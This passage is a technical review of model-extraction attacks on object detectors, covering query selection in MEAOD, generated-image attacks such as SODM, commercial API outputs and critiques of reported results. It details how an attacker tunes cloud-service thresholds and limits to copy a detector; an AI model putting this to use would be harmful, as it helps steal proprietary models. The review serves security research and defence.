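The check uses no queries, because the attacker runs it on their own machine. But the added boxes come from the substitute, so each one that corrects a mistake by the victim makes the copy more accurate but less faithful to the victim. The check also works only for objects that the substitute already detects, so the victim must have boxed enough other hydrants for the substitute to learn to detect them despite the wrong background labels.

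When Li and colleagues added the scale check to the rest of their attack, the copy's mAP50 rose from 0.428 to 0.457 on everyday pictures and from 0.574 to 0.579 on driving scenes. They did not test the confidence threshold separately.

### Using the confidence scores

Developers who label pictures automatically face the same problem as the attacker, and their methods have advanced since MEAOD. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM 3, a large general-purpose vision model, on a small set of labelled pictures, used it to draw boxes on the remaining pictures, and trained small YOLO detectors on both sets. The small detectors learned from boxes, categories and confidences, which many commercial services also return.

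A small YOLOv11 trained only on human-labelled pictures of household waste scored 32.54 mAP50:95 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Adding SAM 3's boxes to the training data, all counted equally, raised the score to 47.95. SAM 3 itself scored 58.81, so plain boxes closed about 59% of the gap, even though the YOLOv11 is a tiny fraction of SAM 3's size. This is encouraging for an attacker, who would usually, however, have no human labels to start from.

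Training on a teacher's boxes can also lower a detector's score. On X-ray images, where SAM 3 scored only 67.5, a mid-sized YOLOv11 fell from 73.0 to 69.8 when Yang and colleagues added SAM 3's boxes to its training data.

They then tried two ways to use the confidence scores, in a slightly different training set-up. The first multiplies each box's part of the loss by the teacher's confidence, so a box at 0.9 counts almost twice as much as a box at 0.5. This raised the score on waste pictures from 48.89 to 50.32. The second, called zero-gating, deals with the hydrant problem. Boxes with confidence between 0.25 and 0.5 stay in the file with a weight of zero. The training program matches candidates to these boxes and then ignores those candidates, so the student isn't taught to treat them as either objects or background.

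Zero-gating raised the score only from 50.32 to 50.47, a difference that a change of random seed could easily produce. Extending the ignored range up to 0.85 lowered the score by 3.37 to 4.56 points, depending on the size of the student, because it excluded too many useful boxes. The argument for zero-gating is sound, but this evidence suggests that weighting by confidence helps more.

Both methods need a box to work on, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, neither can label an object the teacher never proposed. MEAOD's scale check can sometimes label such objects. An attacker could combine them if the service returns scores and doesn't filter out low-confidence boxes.

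### What commercial services return

Research on detector extraction often assumes an interface that returns less information than real ones do. Zhang and colleagues describe detectors as returning only locations and category labels. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024), a paper on a defence, also models an interface without confidence scores. The large cloud services return scores and often let the caller choose the threshold.

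Amazon Rekognition returns a confidence for each label and, for common objects, a box and a separate confidence for each instance. AWS's *DetectLabels* lists a default confidence threshold of 55%, but the caller can set any value from 0 to 100 and receive up to 1,000 labels. Google's ready-made detector returns a name, a score and a box for each object. For detectors that customers train on Google's platform, Google Cloud's *ImageObjectDetectionPredictionParams* lists a default confidence threshold of 0. Microsoft's service returns a name, a confidence and a box for each object, and one version adds a broader parent category with its own confidence, such as "computer" at 0.851 for a laptop at 0.85.

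Ultralytics's hosted service also lets the caller change the NMS threshold. A caller who raises it gets back more of the overlapping boxes and so might recover the second pedestrian.

Limits on the number of results are easier to overlook. Both Google interfaces return ten objects by default. If a street scene contains thirty, an attacker using the default gets no annotations for the other twenty, and the substitute learns to treat them as background. A sensible attacker would raise the limit, lower the threshold as far as it goes and filter the results locally. But none of these services returns a probability for every category in every box, so no change of settings recovers the runner-up categories. Their absence is an even bigger obstacle to recovering the weights than to training a substitute.

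### Detectors without NMS

Most detectors produce duplicates because training matches several candidates to each object and rewards all of them. An end-to-end detector is trained with one-to-one matching, which rewards only one candidate per object. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) reports that an ordinary detector switched to one-to-one matching still produces some duplicates and needs NMS to remove them.

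The timeline in *YOLO26* (2026) shows YOLO versions working without NMS from YOLOv10 in 2024 and presents YOLO26 as free of NMS by design, but YOLO26 has two output heads. According to Ultralytics' *detection head* page, the default is the one-to-many head followed by NMS, and Ultralytics gives accuracy as the reason. A developer has to switch NMS off to get the one-to-one head, so an attacker can't tell from the model's name which kind of list a service returns.

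Without NMS, the detector no longer drops the second pedestrian for standing too close to the first, but much else stays the same. The one-to-one head returns at most 300 rows of six numbers, or 1,800 numbers instead of 705,600. Each row still has one category and one confidence, and a confidence threshold usually still removes the low-scoring rows.

The new possibility is to match the two models' outputs directly. *Object DGCNN* (2021), which concerns detection in 3D scenes, calls distillation neither efficient nor effective when the teacher's output has gone through NMS. Its own detector produces a fixed-size set of predictions, so its distillation method can pair each teacher prediction with one student prediction, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in category and box:

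σ* = argmin over σ of Σⱼ [ −log p_σ(j)(cⱼ) + L_box(bⱼ, b_σ(j)) ]

Here cⱼ and bⱼ are the teacher's j-th category and box, σ(j) is the student prediction paired with them, and p_σ(j)(cⱼ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's category. The pairing needs only a category and a box from the teacher, and a detection service returns both. An attacker whose victim returned all 300 rows could therefore try to train an end-to-end substitute in the same way. A service that dropped rows below a confidence of 0.25 would remove most of them, and the attacker would again have only a short list of boxes to train on.

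## Querying detectors with real images

A detector returns an empty list for most unrelated pictures, so an attacker using real images needs ones that resemble the victim's training data, and then has to choose which of them to query with. MEAOD, published by Li and colleagues in December 2023, is the most detailed study of that choice. It also contains the label repairs described above.

The attacker in MEAOD knows which categories the victim detects, and receives a box, a category and a confidence for each object. They have also collected a large pool of unlabelled pictures from the same field, such as street scenes for a driving detector. They can make 10,000 queries. They use 6,000 on pictures chosen from the pool by active learning, and 4,000 on pictures from web searches, which supply categories that are rare in the pool.

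### Choosing pictures from the pool

As in ActiveThief, the attacker works in rounds and uses the partly trained substitute to rank each unsent picture x by a score U(x). The score can draw on the substitute's candidate boxes before NMS, because the attacker can read all of the substitute's output.

Selection rules made for classifiers need some adapting for detectors. The entropy rule in ActiveThief uses one set of probabilities per image, while a detector produces one set per object and can also be uncertain about the object's boundaries. Choi, Elezi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling* that most earlier active learning methods for detectors either needed several models or extended a classifier method and so judged an image only by its category scores. Their detector predicts a probability distribution for each box position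 and each category, and they combine the uncertainty of both. MEAOD also covers both, with simpler calculations.

For each object oᵢ that the substitute finds, the classification uncertainty is

U_c(oᵢ) = C_obj(oᵢ) · (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

where C_obj is the objectness score and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest category probabilities. A small gap between p₁ and p₂ means that the substitute can barely separate the two categories, so the uncertainty is high. Li and colleagues base this part on Brust, Käding and Denzler (2018), *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection*.

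The localisation uncertainty compares the candidate boxes for the same object:

U_p(oᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − IoU(bᵢ₀, bᵢⱼ))

Here bᵢ₀ is the most confident candidate and the bᵢⱼ are the others. The more the other boxes stray from the best one, the larger the sum. The score of the whole picture multiplies the two uncertainties for each object and adds up the products:

U(x) = Σᵢ U_c(oᵢ) · U_p(oᵢ)

Suppose a picture shows a van, and the substitute gives it an objectness of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.6 for truck and 0.5 for car. (The YOLO versions in MEAOD score each category separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.) The gap between the two probabilities is 0.1, so U_c = 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729. Two other candidates overlap the best box with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.7, so U_p = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The van adds 0.729 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29 to the picture's score. If the probabilities were 0.95 for truck and 0.05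 for car, U_c would be 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and the van would add 0.0036, about one-eightieth as much.

If an object has only one candidate box, U_p is 0, so the multiplication makes the object add nothing, even when the substitute's category prediction is highly uncertain. This could happen with a small, distant object that triggers a single weak candidate, and the attacker might well want the victim's answer for it.

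U_p also grows with the number of candidates, because it is a sum. Ten extra candidates with an IoU of 0.8 each give U_p = 2.0, while the van's two candidates, which also average 0.8, give 0.4. Large objects tend to attract more candidates, so the score probably favours them. It also favours crowded pictures, since every uncertain object adds to the total. That suits an attacker who pays per picture and wants many boxes for the money, but NMS deletes the most correct boxes on neighbouring objects in crowded pictures, so their labels have more gaps.

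In the first round, the substitute hasn't been trained on any of the victim's outputs, so the scores depend entirely on its starting weights. Li and colleagues also worry that in later rounds it may overfit to the earliest batches. They accept that more elaborate selection methods designed for detectors could replace theirs, but these would take more computation.

### Web pictures for rare categories

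An attacker's pool of street scenes will contain thousands of cars and pedestrians but perhaps very few traffic cones. Once the first 6,000 answers are in, the attacker counts the boxes per category and searches the web for the rare ones, combining the category name with the setting. Many of the results are useless, so the attacker scores each one with the partly trained substitute:

S(x) = α · mean(Conf(x)) + std(Conf(x)) · size(x)

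Conf(x) is the set of objectness scores for all the boxes the substitute finds in the picture, std is their standard deviation, size(x) is the size of the picture and α is a weight the attacker sets. Li and colleagues use the mean score as a sign of how well the picture suits the task. A high standard deviation suggests clear objects that stand out from the background, and larger pictures tend to hold more information.

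Two images of the same size could each have four boxes, with objectness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. Both have a mean score of 0.475, but the standard deviations are about 0.38 and 0.04, so choosing queries by standard deviation would strongly favor the first image.

S(x) has no term for the category being searched for. If a search for traffic cones returns a large, sharp photograph of parked cars, the cars alone can give it a high score. Only the search words link the image to the category the attacker needs more examples of. The substitute model is little help in judging whether the image matches, because it was trained on so few examples of that category.

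### The experiments

Li and colleagues trained victims on COCO, cut down to the 20 categories it shares with VOC, and on nuImages, a set of driving scenes whose 23 categories they merged into ten. The attacker drew query images from the VOC training set for the COCO victims, and from the training set of BDD100k, another driving dataset, for the nuImages victims. The test images came from the victim's dataset, so the copies were tested on images from a different source than their training images.

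The victim architectures were three one-stage detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv7), which predict boxes and categories in a single pass, and the older Fast R-CNN, which handles location and category in separate parts. The substitutes were all YOLO models. The attacker used the victim's own architecture in the grey-box runs and a different one in the black-box runs.

Li and colleagues compared MEAOD with two other methods. The first picked 10,000 images from the pool at random. The second was a modified version of CloudLeak (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an attack on cloud services for both classification and detection. Li and colleagues kept CloudLeak's active learning but dropped its adversarial changes to the images, because they expected altered images to harm the substitute's training.

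The table gives mAP50 for each copy, with the share of the victim's score in brackets for MEAOD.

| Dataset | Victim (its mAP50) | Substitute | Random | CloudLeak's selection | MEAOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | YOLOv5 (0.641) | YOLOv5 | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.457 (71.3%) |
| COCO | YOLOv7 (0.697) | YOLOv7 | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.455 (65.3%) |
| COCO | YOLOv7 (0.697) | YOLOv5 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.454 (65.1%) |
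| COCO | YOLOv3 (0.653) | YOLOv5 | 0.377 | 0.391 | 0.424 (64.9%) |
| COCO | Fast R-CNN (0.554) | YOLOv5 | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.447 (80.7%) |
| COCO | YOLOv5 (0.641) | YOLOv7 | 0.401 | 0.382 | 0.435 (67.9%) |
| nuImages | YOLOv5 (0.719) | YOLOv5 | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.579 (80.5%) |
| nuImages | YOLOv7 (0.794) | YOLOv7 | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.554 (69.7%) |
| nuImages | YOLOv7 (0.794) | YOLOv5 | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.576 (72.5%) |
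| nuImages | YOLOv3 (0.742) | YOLOv5 | 0.481 | 0.472 | 0.552 (74.4%) |
| nuImages | Fast R-CNN (0.615) | YOLOv5 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.523 (85.0%) |
| nuImages | YOLOv5 (0.719) | YOLOv7 | 0.439 | 0.447 | 0.543 (75.5%) |

MEAOD had the best mAP50 in all twelve rows. Its average lead over random choice was 0.054 on COCO and 0.094 on nuImages. It also led on the stricter mAP50:95 in eleven rows. In the other row, CloudLeak led with a score of 0.318 against the YOLOv3 victim on COCO. That score is probably a misprint, since it is 81% of that copy's mAP50, while the other copies' mAP50:95 scores are about 49% to 70% of their mAP50.

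MEAOD claims in its abstract that its copies reach "over 70%" of the victim's performance with 10,000 queries. Five of the twelve reported results are below 70%, four of them on COCO (65.3%, 65.1%, 64.9% and 67.9%). The highest COCO percentage, 80.7%, came from copying the weakest victim, and that copy had a lower mAP50 than the copy that reached 71.3% of its victim's performance.

Knowing the victim's architecture hardly helped. Against the YOLOv7 victims, a YOLOv5 substitute did as well as a YOLOv7 one on COCO and better on nuImages. Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the query images matters more than knowing the architecture. Their results support this for YOLO substitutes, though the YOLOv5 substitutes may have been easier to train on 10,000 images.

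### Does a classifier's selection rule work on detectors?

The CloudLeak column comes closest to a direct test of whether query selection carries over from classifiers, and the result is poor. CloudLeak's selection did worse than random choice in four of the twelve rows on mAP50 and in five on mAP50:95. On average it beat random choice by 0.009 in mAP50, and most of that lead came from the two nuImages runs in which the substitute shared the victim's architecture. In the other ten rows the average lead was 0.002.

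This comparison tests only part of CloudLeak, because it leaves out the adversarial pictures. It also doesn't show that MEAOD's uncertainty score is a better selection rule, because the MEAOD column includes the web pictures and the repaired labels. Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between CloudLeak's selection and MEAOD's active learning alone, with YOLOv5 as both victim and substitute. MEAOD's rule scored higher on COCO (0.428 to 0.391) but lower on nuImages (0.529 to 0.551).

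Adding localisation uncertainty helped on everyday pictures but seems not to have helped on driving scenes. Li and colleagues argue that classifier methods did poorly because they ignore box positions. That is plausible, but it predicts an improvement on both datasets. The tables give one figure per set-up with no spread across repeated runs, so it's hard to know whether a difference of 0.02 is more than noise.

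### What each part of MEAOD contributed

The same YOLOv5 runs show what happened when Li and colleagues switched parts of the attack on and off, at the same query budget.

| Parts in use | COCO mAP50 | COCO mAP50:95 | nuImages mAP50 | nuImages mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.399 | 0.239 | 0.505 | 0.305 |
| Active learning | 0.428 | 0.247 | 0.529 | 0.317 |
| Random choice + web pictures | 0.396 | 0.242 | 0.495 | 0.299 |
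| Active learning + web pictures | 0.428 | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.351 |
| Active learning + label repair | 0.430 | 0.250 | 0.552 | 0.339 |
| All three | 0.457 | 0.291 | 0.579 | 0.354 |

Active learning raised mAP50 modestly on both datasets, by 0.029 and 0.024. Li and colleagues cite their comparison without active learning as evidence that web pictures help, but in that comparison the web pictures slightly lowered mAP50 on both datasets.

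After active learning, the web pictures did help on nuImages, by 0.045. On COCO they did not change mAP50 and raised mAP50:95 by 0.013. A plausible reason for the difference is that the VOC pool already covers the 20 categories of the COCO victims, whereas pictures of ordinary traffic contain few examples of several object types a driving detector looks for. A substitute trained on better-chosen pictures should also be better at filtering web results.

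The effect of the label repair is harder to explain. Added to active learning alone, it improved the result by 0.002 on COCO and 0.023 on nuImages. When the attack also used web pictures, the label repair helped more on COCO than on nuImages. The parts may interact, but random variation between training runs could also produce this pattern. The safest conclusion is that the full attack beat random choice by 0.058 on COCO and 0.074 on nuImages, and that how much each part contributed is uncertain.

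The paper also gives the wrong percentage for active learning with label repair on nuImages. It prints 80.5%, but a score of 0.552 against the victim's 0.719 is 76.8%.

### Budget and cost

Li and colleagues also varied the budget from 5,000 to 25,000 queries in steps of 5,000, using YOLOv5 models and the same 3:2 split between pool and web. Performance rose with the budget and then levelled off at no more than about 86% of the victim's mAP50. On nuImages the copy had already reached 80.5% with 10,000 queries, so increasing the budget to 25,000 added at most five or six points.

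Li and colleagues observe that the levelling-off came as the queries used a larger share of the pictures the attacker had collected. But on nuImages the attacker had 93,690 pictures, so even 25,000 queries left most of them unused, and a shortage of pictures can't fully explain the levelling-off there.

On two graphics cards, the nuImages victims took between 81 and 127 hours to train, while their copies took 27 to 28 hours. The attacker collected more pictures than the 60,655 in the victim's training set, but those pictures needed no human labels, which are usually the expensive part of a detection dataset.

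### Stealing only some categories

Some attackers want only part of what the victim can do, such as detecting pedestrians but not animals. To simulate this case, Li and colleagues ranked the nuImages categories by frequency and tried to copy only the most frequent ones. The YOLOv5 substitute scored higher when it had fewer categories to copy, whether the victim was YOLOv5 or YOLOv7.

Part of that improvement is probably arithmetic, because mAP is an average over categories. A copy that scores 0.80 on five common categories and 0.35 on five rare ones has an mAP of 0.575. If the attacker drops the rare five, the mAP rises to 0.80 even though the copy is no better at detecting the common ones. Showing that a narrow attack steals more would require comparing scores on the same categories when the attack includes the others and when it leaves them out.

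A narrow attack does have an advantage in queries. MEAOD's second stage takes 40% of the query budget to supply rare categories, so an attacker who doesn't want those can use the queries on common ones. They can also delete unwanted boxes from the label files without the usual harm of missing annotations, because they want the copy to treat animals as background.

### The missing control

VOC and BDD100k are public benchmarks whose images already have human-drawn boxes, so an attacker with VOC could train a detector on those labels without querying the victim. The main text of MEAOD doesn't include the obvious control, a substitute trained on the same VOC images with their human labels. It also doesn't report the substitutes' scores before any queries, so readers can't calculate the gap closed. It's unclear how much of the copy's 0.457 on COCO came from the victim and how much from suitable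 images and a good architecture.

Koda and Morikawa ran that control while testing their defence. They trained a victim on each of three datasets using YOLOv8s, a small recent YOLO model. For each victim, they then trained two models with the even smaller YOLOv8n, one on the victim's answers and the other on human labels for the same pictures. The scores are mAP50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Pictures for the copy | Victim | Copy trained on victim's answers | Same network, human labels |
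|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 2,259 | 70.75 | 67.38 | 71.35 |
| Traffic signs | 692 | 96.60 | 82.41 | 82.34 |
| COCO subset, 80 categories | 4,447 | 64.82 | 52.29 | 53.09 |

The victim's answers were almost as good as human labels on traffic signs and COCO, and about four points worse on VOC. The traffic-sign copy scored 14 points below its victim, but so did the control network trained on perfect labels. The gap is therefore more likely due to the small number of pictures (the victim had 3,298) and the smaller network than to errors in the victim's answers. On this evidence, occasional missing boxes are a minor problem for the attacker, at least when the victim is accurate and the pictures come from the same source as its training data.

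That last condition doesn't hold in MEAOD, where the pool and the victim's training data came from different datasets. The control there could have favored either the human labels or the victim's outputs. VOC's human labels contain fewer mistakes than a detector's outputs, but a COCO victim's outputs follow COCO's conventions for what to label and where to draw the boxes, as do the labels on the test images.

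### Since 2023

No newer attack that queries detectors with real images seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) reused CloudLeak and MEAOD to test a defence, and added aerial photographs to the two earlier settings. It lists the narrow range of available attacks among its limitations. Koda and Morikawa (2025) carried out a plain extraction without selecting images.

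The evidence on choosing real images for detectors therefore comes mainly from one paper, whose newest victim is YOLOv7. The most recent work on stealing detectors, a March 2026 dissertation (Leao, 2026), describes OD-Copycat, which queries the victim only with synthetic images and recovers more than 83% of the victim's performance.

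## Querying detectors with generated images

MEAOD requires thousands of real images from the victim model's domain. An image generator can produce pictures of most everyday objects on request, and the victim is much less likely to return an empty list of detections when an image shows one of its categories. Three attacks from 2022 and 2023 and a fourth from 2026 replace some or all of the real images with generated ones.

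### Imitated Detectors

In *Imitated Detectors*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022) start with a few real images. They then give short prompts to a text-to-image model and send the generated images to the victim detector.

The attacker in Imitated Detectors also sends the victim adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to mislead a network. Computing the alterations against the victim would require its weights, so the attacker computes them against another detector and relies on transfer, the tendency of a change that misleads one network to mislead others too. The victim's outputs for these images help to train the substitute because they show where the victim's predictions start to change. Oliynyk and colleagues describe attacks with the opposite purpose, in which the attacker trains a substitute first and then uses it to make adversarial examples that transfer to the original.

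Li and colleagues object that the generated images may contain poor objects and lack backgrounds. The poor objects are partly due to the age of the image-generation work they cite for the attack, which dates from 2020 and 2021, before Stable Diffusion. Without realistic backgrounds, a substitute trained on dogs against an almost empty background gets little practice at ignoring fences, shadows and shop signs, and will probably report false detections on them.

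Liang and colleagues copied only the 20 categories in VOC, which are common objects such as dogs, buses and bottles. Li and colleagues expected the attack to do worse on real-world scenes but didn't run it, because the code wasn't public and the attack needed an extra text-to-image model.

### Training a generator against a detector

Data-free extraction trains its own generator during the attack, so the attacker has to estimate how the disagreement d(x) between victim and substitute changes when the picture x changes. Truong and colleagues measure disagreement by the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' outputs, and estimate its slope with a forward difference:

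slope ≈ [ d(x + εu) − d(x) ] / ε

Here u is a random direction and ε is a tiny step. The same calculation can work for a bounding box. Suppose the victim puts the left edge of a bus at pixel 212.0 and the substitute puts it at 220.0. If a tiny change to the picture moves the victim's edge to 211.9 and leaves the substitute's at 220.0, the disagreement grows from 8.0 to 8.1 pixels, so the generator should change its pictures further in that direction.

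The estimate fails when the victim returns no boxes. An untrained generator produces images close to noise, and a detector with a confidence threshold will usually return an empty list both before and after the change. The generator then gets no training signal, whereas a classifier's probabilities would have shifted slightly. Boxes also appear or vanish when their confidence crosses the threshold, which makes the estimated slope jump.

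*Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) extends the generator method to box coordinates and claims the first black-box attack to do so. It treats the coordinates as a regression problem, predicting numbers instead of categories, and identifies the loss function and a new generator set-up as key to the attack's success. The abstract describes the results as significant and the number of queries as reasonable, but gives no figure for either.

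Generator attacks on classifiers have needed millions of queries, which would be expensive on a paid service. Truong and colleagues see a bigger threat to models that run on a customer's device, where queries are usually free and unlimited. A camera with a built-in detector would be an example.

Chawla, Yin and colleagues (2021) had already copied detectors without real images in *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection*, but they had the teacher's weights. Their method, DIODE, samples categories and box positions, then adjusts an image until the teacher detects those objects there. Random alterations during this process improve both the images and the student. Someone with the weights can compute exact gradients from the raw candidate detections, before any threshold or NMS, and so can keep adjusting an image even when the final list of detections is empty.

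### How SODM makes its pictures

Zhang and colleagues generate images with Stable Diffusion, a ready-made text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. Generating the images requires no queries to the target detector.

Their attacker starts without knowing the victim's categories. To find them, the attacker sends the victim web images of many objects and lists every category returned with a confidence above 0.8. This step needs confidence scores, and it finds only the categories the attacker thinks to look for. Guessing the categories is easy for VOC but would be harder for a detector of weld defects. ChatGPT then writes prompts for the listed categories, and Stable Diffusion generates images from the prompts.

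The attacker makes two altered versions of the generated set. The first uses random erasing, which blanks out a random patch of each image. If the patch covers an important part of an object, the victim model's output may change, which shows what the model relied on.

The second version consists of adversarial examples, which the attacker computes against Mask R-CNN, a public detector. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes these images informative. Suppose the victim has two candidate boxes for a bus, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and NMS normally deletes the second. If the altered image lowers the first score to 0.5, the victim returns the second box, which the attacker would not otherwise have seen. Li and colleagues, by contrast, expected adversarial images to harm the substitute.

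The victim model labels the plain, erased and adversarial pictures. The attacker can train on any one of these sets, any two or all three, which gives seven possible training sets. They choose the best one and can filter it to remove redundant pictures.

### The RetinaNet experiment

The victim was a RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part that turns an image into features). Zhang and colleagues started from weights pre-trained on COCO and trained the detector on the 5,717 training images in VOC2012. On 5,823 test images, it reached an mAP50:95 of 0.537 and an mAP50 of 0.769.

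The substitutes were another RetinaNet, an SSD (an older one-stage detector) and a Faster R-CNN (a two-stage detector), all with ResNet-50 backbones. The table gives their mAP50:95 on the same test images.

| Training pictures | Queries listed | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9,633 | 0.430 | 0.335 | 0.427 |
| Erased | 9,460 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.434 |
| Adversarial | 9,155 | 0.483 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
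| Plain + erased | 14,295 | 0.481 | 0.362 | 0.428 |
| Plain + adversarial | 13,964 | 0.483 | 0.361 | 0.436 |
| Erased + adversarial | 8,993 | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| All three | 18,626 | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.441 |

The RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN copies reached about 80% of the victim's score with plain generated pictures alone. The altered pictures raised the RetinaNet's score by about 0.05, whichever kind the attacker used, the SSD's by 0.017 to 0.032, and the Faster R-CNN's by at most 0.014. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per set-up, so the RetinaNet's 0.430 on plain pictures could come from an unlucky run.

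Their explanation is that the victim's answers to altered pictures reveal more about its decision boundaries. But random erasing is also commonly used to improve training when there is no victim. An attacker could blank out patches on their own machine and reuse the boxes the victim returned for the original pictures, without making more queries. Without a comparison to this approach, it's unclear whether the extra answers helped or the substitute just benefited from more varied pictures.

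Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a substitute copies the victim better when its structure is closer to the victim's. The RetinaNet did have the best mAP50:95, but its best mAP50 was only slightly higher than the Faster R-CNN's (0.728 versus 0.722). The SSD scored well below both, largely because it found few small objects, a known weakness of that design.

All three substitutes got much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with MobileNet-v3-large. They attribute this to MobileNet being from a different family than the victim's backbone. But MobileNet is a much smaller network, designed for phones, and would probably make a weaker detector whatever the victim was. Testing both backbones against a MobileNet victim would separate the two explanations. Matching the victim's batch size of 4 didn't help, since a batch size of 8 gave better copies.

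### How many queries SODM used

The 8,993 given for erased and adversarial pictures together can't be the union of sets of 9,460 and 9,155, because a union can't be smaller than either set. The four combined rows are consistent with one another, though. Adding erased pictures to the 9,633 plain ones gives 14,295, an increase of 4,662. Adding adversarial pictures instead gives 13,964, an increase of 4,331. The two increases sum to 8,993, and adding the 9,633 plain pictures gives 18,626.

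There were probably 4,662 erased pictures and 4,331 adversarial ones. If so, the rows listing 9,460 and 9,155 might each include about 4,800 plain pictures, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain those numbers.

In their procedure, the victim labels all three sets before the attacker chooses among them. This takes 18,626 queries if the combined rows are right, or 28,248 if the three single-set figures count separate pictures. Neither total includes the web pictures used to discover the categories, which the written algorithm doesn't deduct from the query budget. An attacker who already knew which combination to use would need only 8,993 queries.

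The algorithm includes a step for selecting the best training set but gives no method for doing so. The published scores for all seven come from the test images, which a real attacker might not have. The attacker could instead hold back some of the victim's outputs from training and choose the copy that matches them most closely.

Choosing the training pictures on the test set doesn't seem to have inflated the reported score. For their comparison with other attacks, Zhang and colleagues used the Faster R-CNN trained on erased and adversarial pictures, which scored 0.429, although the same network scored 0.441 when trained on all three sets. The chosen set has the lowest query count in the table, so the choice mostly lowers the attack's reported query count.

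### Filtering by mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the pixels of one picture reveal about the pixels of another. For pictures X and Y,

MI(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixel values, P(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and P(x) and P(y) are how often each occurs in its own picture. Take two pictures made up of equal numbers of black and white pixels. If they are identical, the pairs black-black and white-white each have a probability of 0.5, and the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. If their pixels are unrelated, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25 and the mutual information is 0.

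A high value suggests that one of the two pictures is redundant. An erased picture and an adversarial one made from the same original would score high, so the filter could remove one of them. The measure compares pixels in matching positions, so the filter would be less likely to remove one of two different drawings that show the same kind of dog in different places.

The filter cut the listed queries from 8,993 to 8,390, or 6.7%, and lowered the copy's mAP50:95 from 0.429 to 0.416. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the filter runs after the victim has labelled the pictures, so the attacker has already sent the queries they count as saved. The filter could easily run before labelling, since its formula uses only the pictures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test deleting 603 pictures at random, which might have lowered the score by about as much.

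### What the substitutes started from

Zhang and colleagues say that the victim started from COCO weights but don't say what the substitutes started from. COCO includes all 20 VOC categories, and anyone can download a detector trained on it. A substitute that started from such a detector would already be able to detect dogs and buses before its first query, and much of its final score could come from COCO. If instead only its backbone had been pre-trained on a classification dataset, the same score would be much stronger evidence of extraction.

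The scores are mixed evidence on whether the substitutes started from COCO weights. On small objects, the Faster R-CNN trained on all three sets reached 0.216, slightly above the victim's 0.203. That is hard to explain by the victim's answers alone, but COCO weights could explain it because COCO contains many small objects. However, in the comparison of attacks, the Faster R-CNN trained by the Knockoff Nets method scored only 0.031 when a box had to reach an IoU of 0.75. A detector that started from COCO weights would normally place its boxes far better, unless training on bad labels had ruined it. Scoring each substitute before any queries would have settled the question.

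### Why Knockoff Nets fails on a detector

Zhang and colleagues compared SODM with two other attacks, using a Faster R-CNN substitute each time.

| Attack | Source of pictures | Queries listed | mAP50:95 | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Public | 35,780 | 0.073 | 0.207 |
| Imitated Detectors | 25% public | 12,000 | 0.376 | 0.612 |
| SODM | Generated | 8,993 | 0.429 | 0.716 |
| SODM, filtered | Generated | 8,390 | 0.416 | 0.689 |

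Knockoff Nets queries the target model with images unrelated to its task, for which a detector can return no detections. If enough queries return none, the substitute learns mainly to output low confidence scores.

This probably explains much of the collapse, but VOC's categories include people, cars and chairs, which appear in many public photographs. Zhang and colleagues don't name the public collection they used or report how many of the 35,780 pictures got no boxes from the detector. The substitute's low score at an IoU of 0.75 also shows that it placed its few correct boxes badly, so it may have had trouble learning from the boxes it did receive.

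An attacker who sends random pictures to a detector can do reasonably well if most of them contain its categories. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 random pictures from a pool that suited the victim gave copies with 55% to 72% of its mAP50, while the Knockoff Nets copy reached 27% with more than three times as many. Random selection itself therefore doesn't explain the weaker Knockoff Nets result.

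The Imitated Detectors row probably comes from a reconstruction, since Li and colleagues found no public code that same year. SODM leads it by 0.053 on mAP50:95 and 0.104 on mAP50. Most of that lead seems to come from the image generator, because the Faster R-CNN scored 0.427 on plain Stable Diffusion pictures, 0.051 ahead of Imitated Detectors. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 93% is based on mAP50, while on mAP50:95 the copy reached 80% of the victim's score.

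### Newer image generators

OD-Copycat, the 2026 attack by Leao, seems to be the only recent attack on detectors that uses diffusion models. Leao hypothesizes that extraction depends mainly on the quality of the attacker's training images. The attack therefore uses the victim to guide how images are generated and filtered, and trains on the victim's labels without confidence scores. However, filtering by the victim's answers uses queries on images that the attacker then discards.

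The same dissertation shows that a few real pictures can still help. In Leao's attack on classifiers, the attacker mixes a few real pictures from the victim's field into a large set of unrelated ones. With ten real pictures, the copies' average performance rose from 85.5% to 92.8%, and the attack needed at most a sixth as much data.

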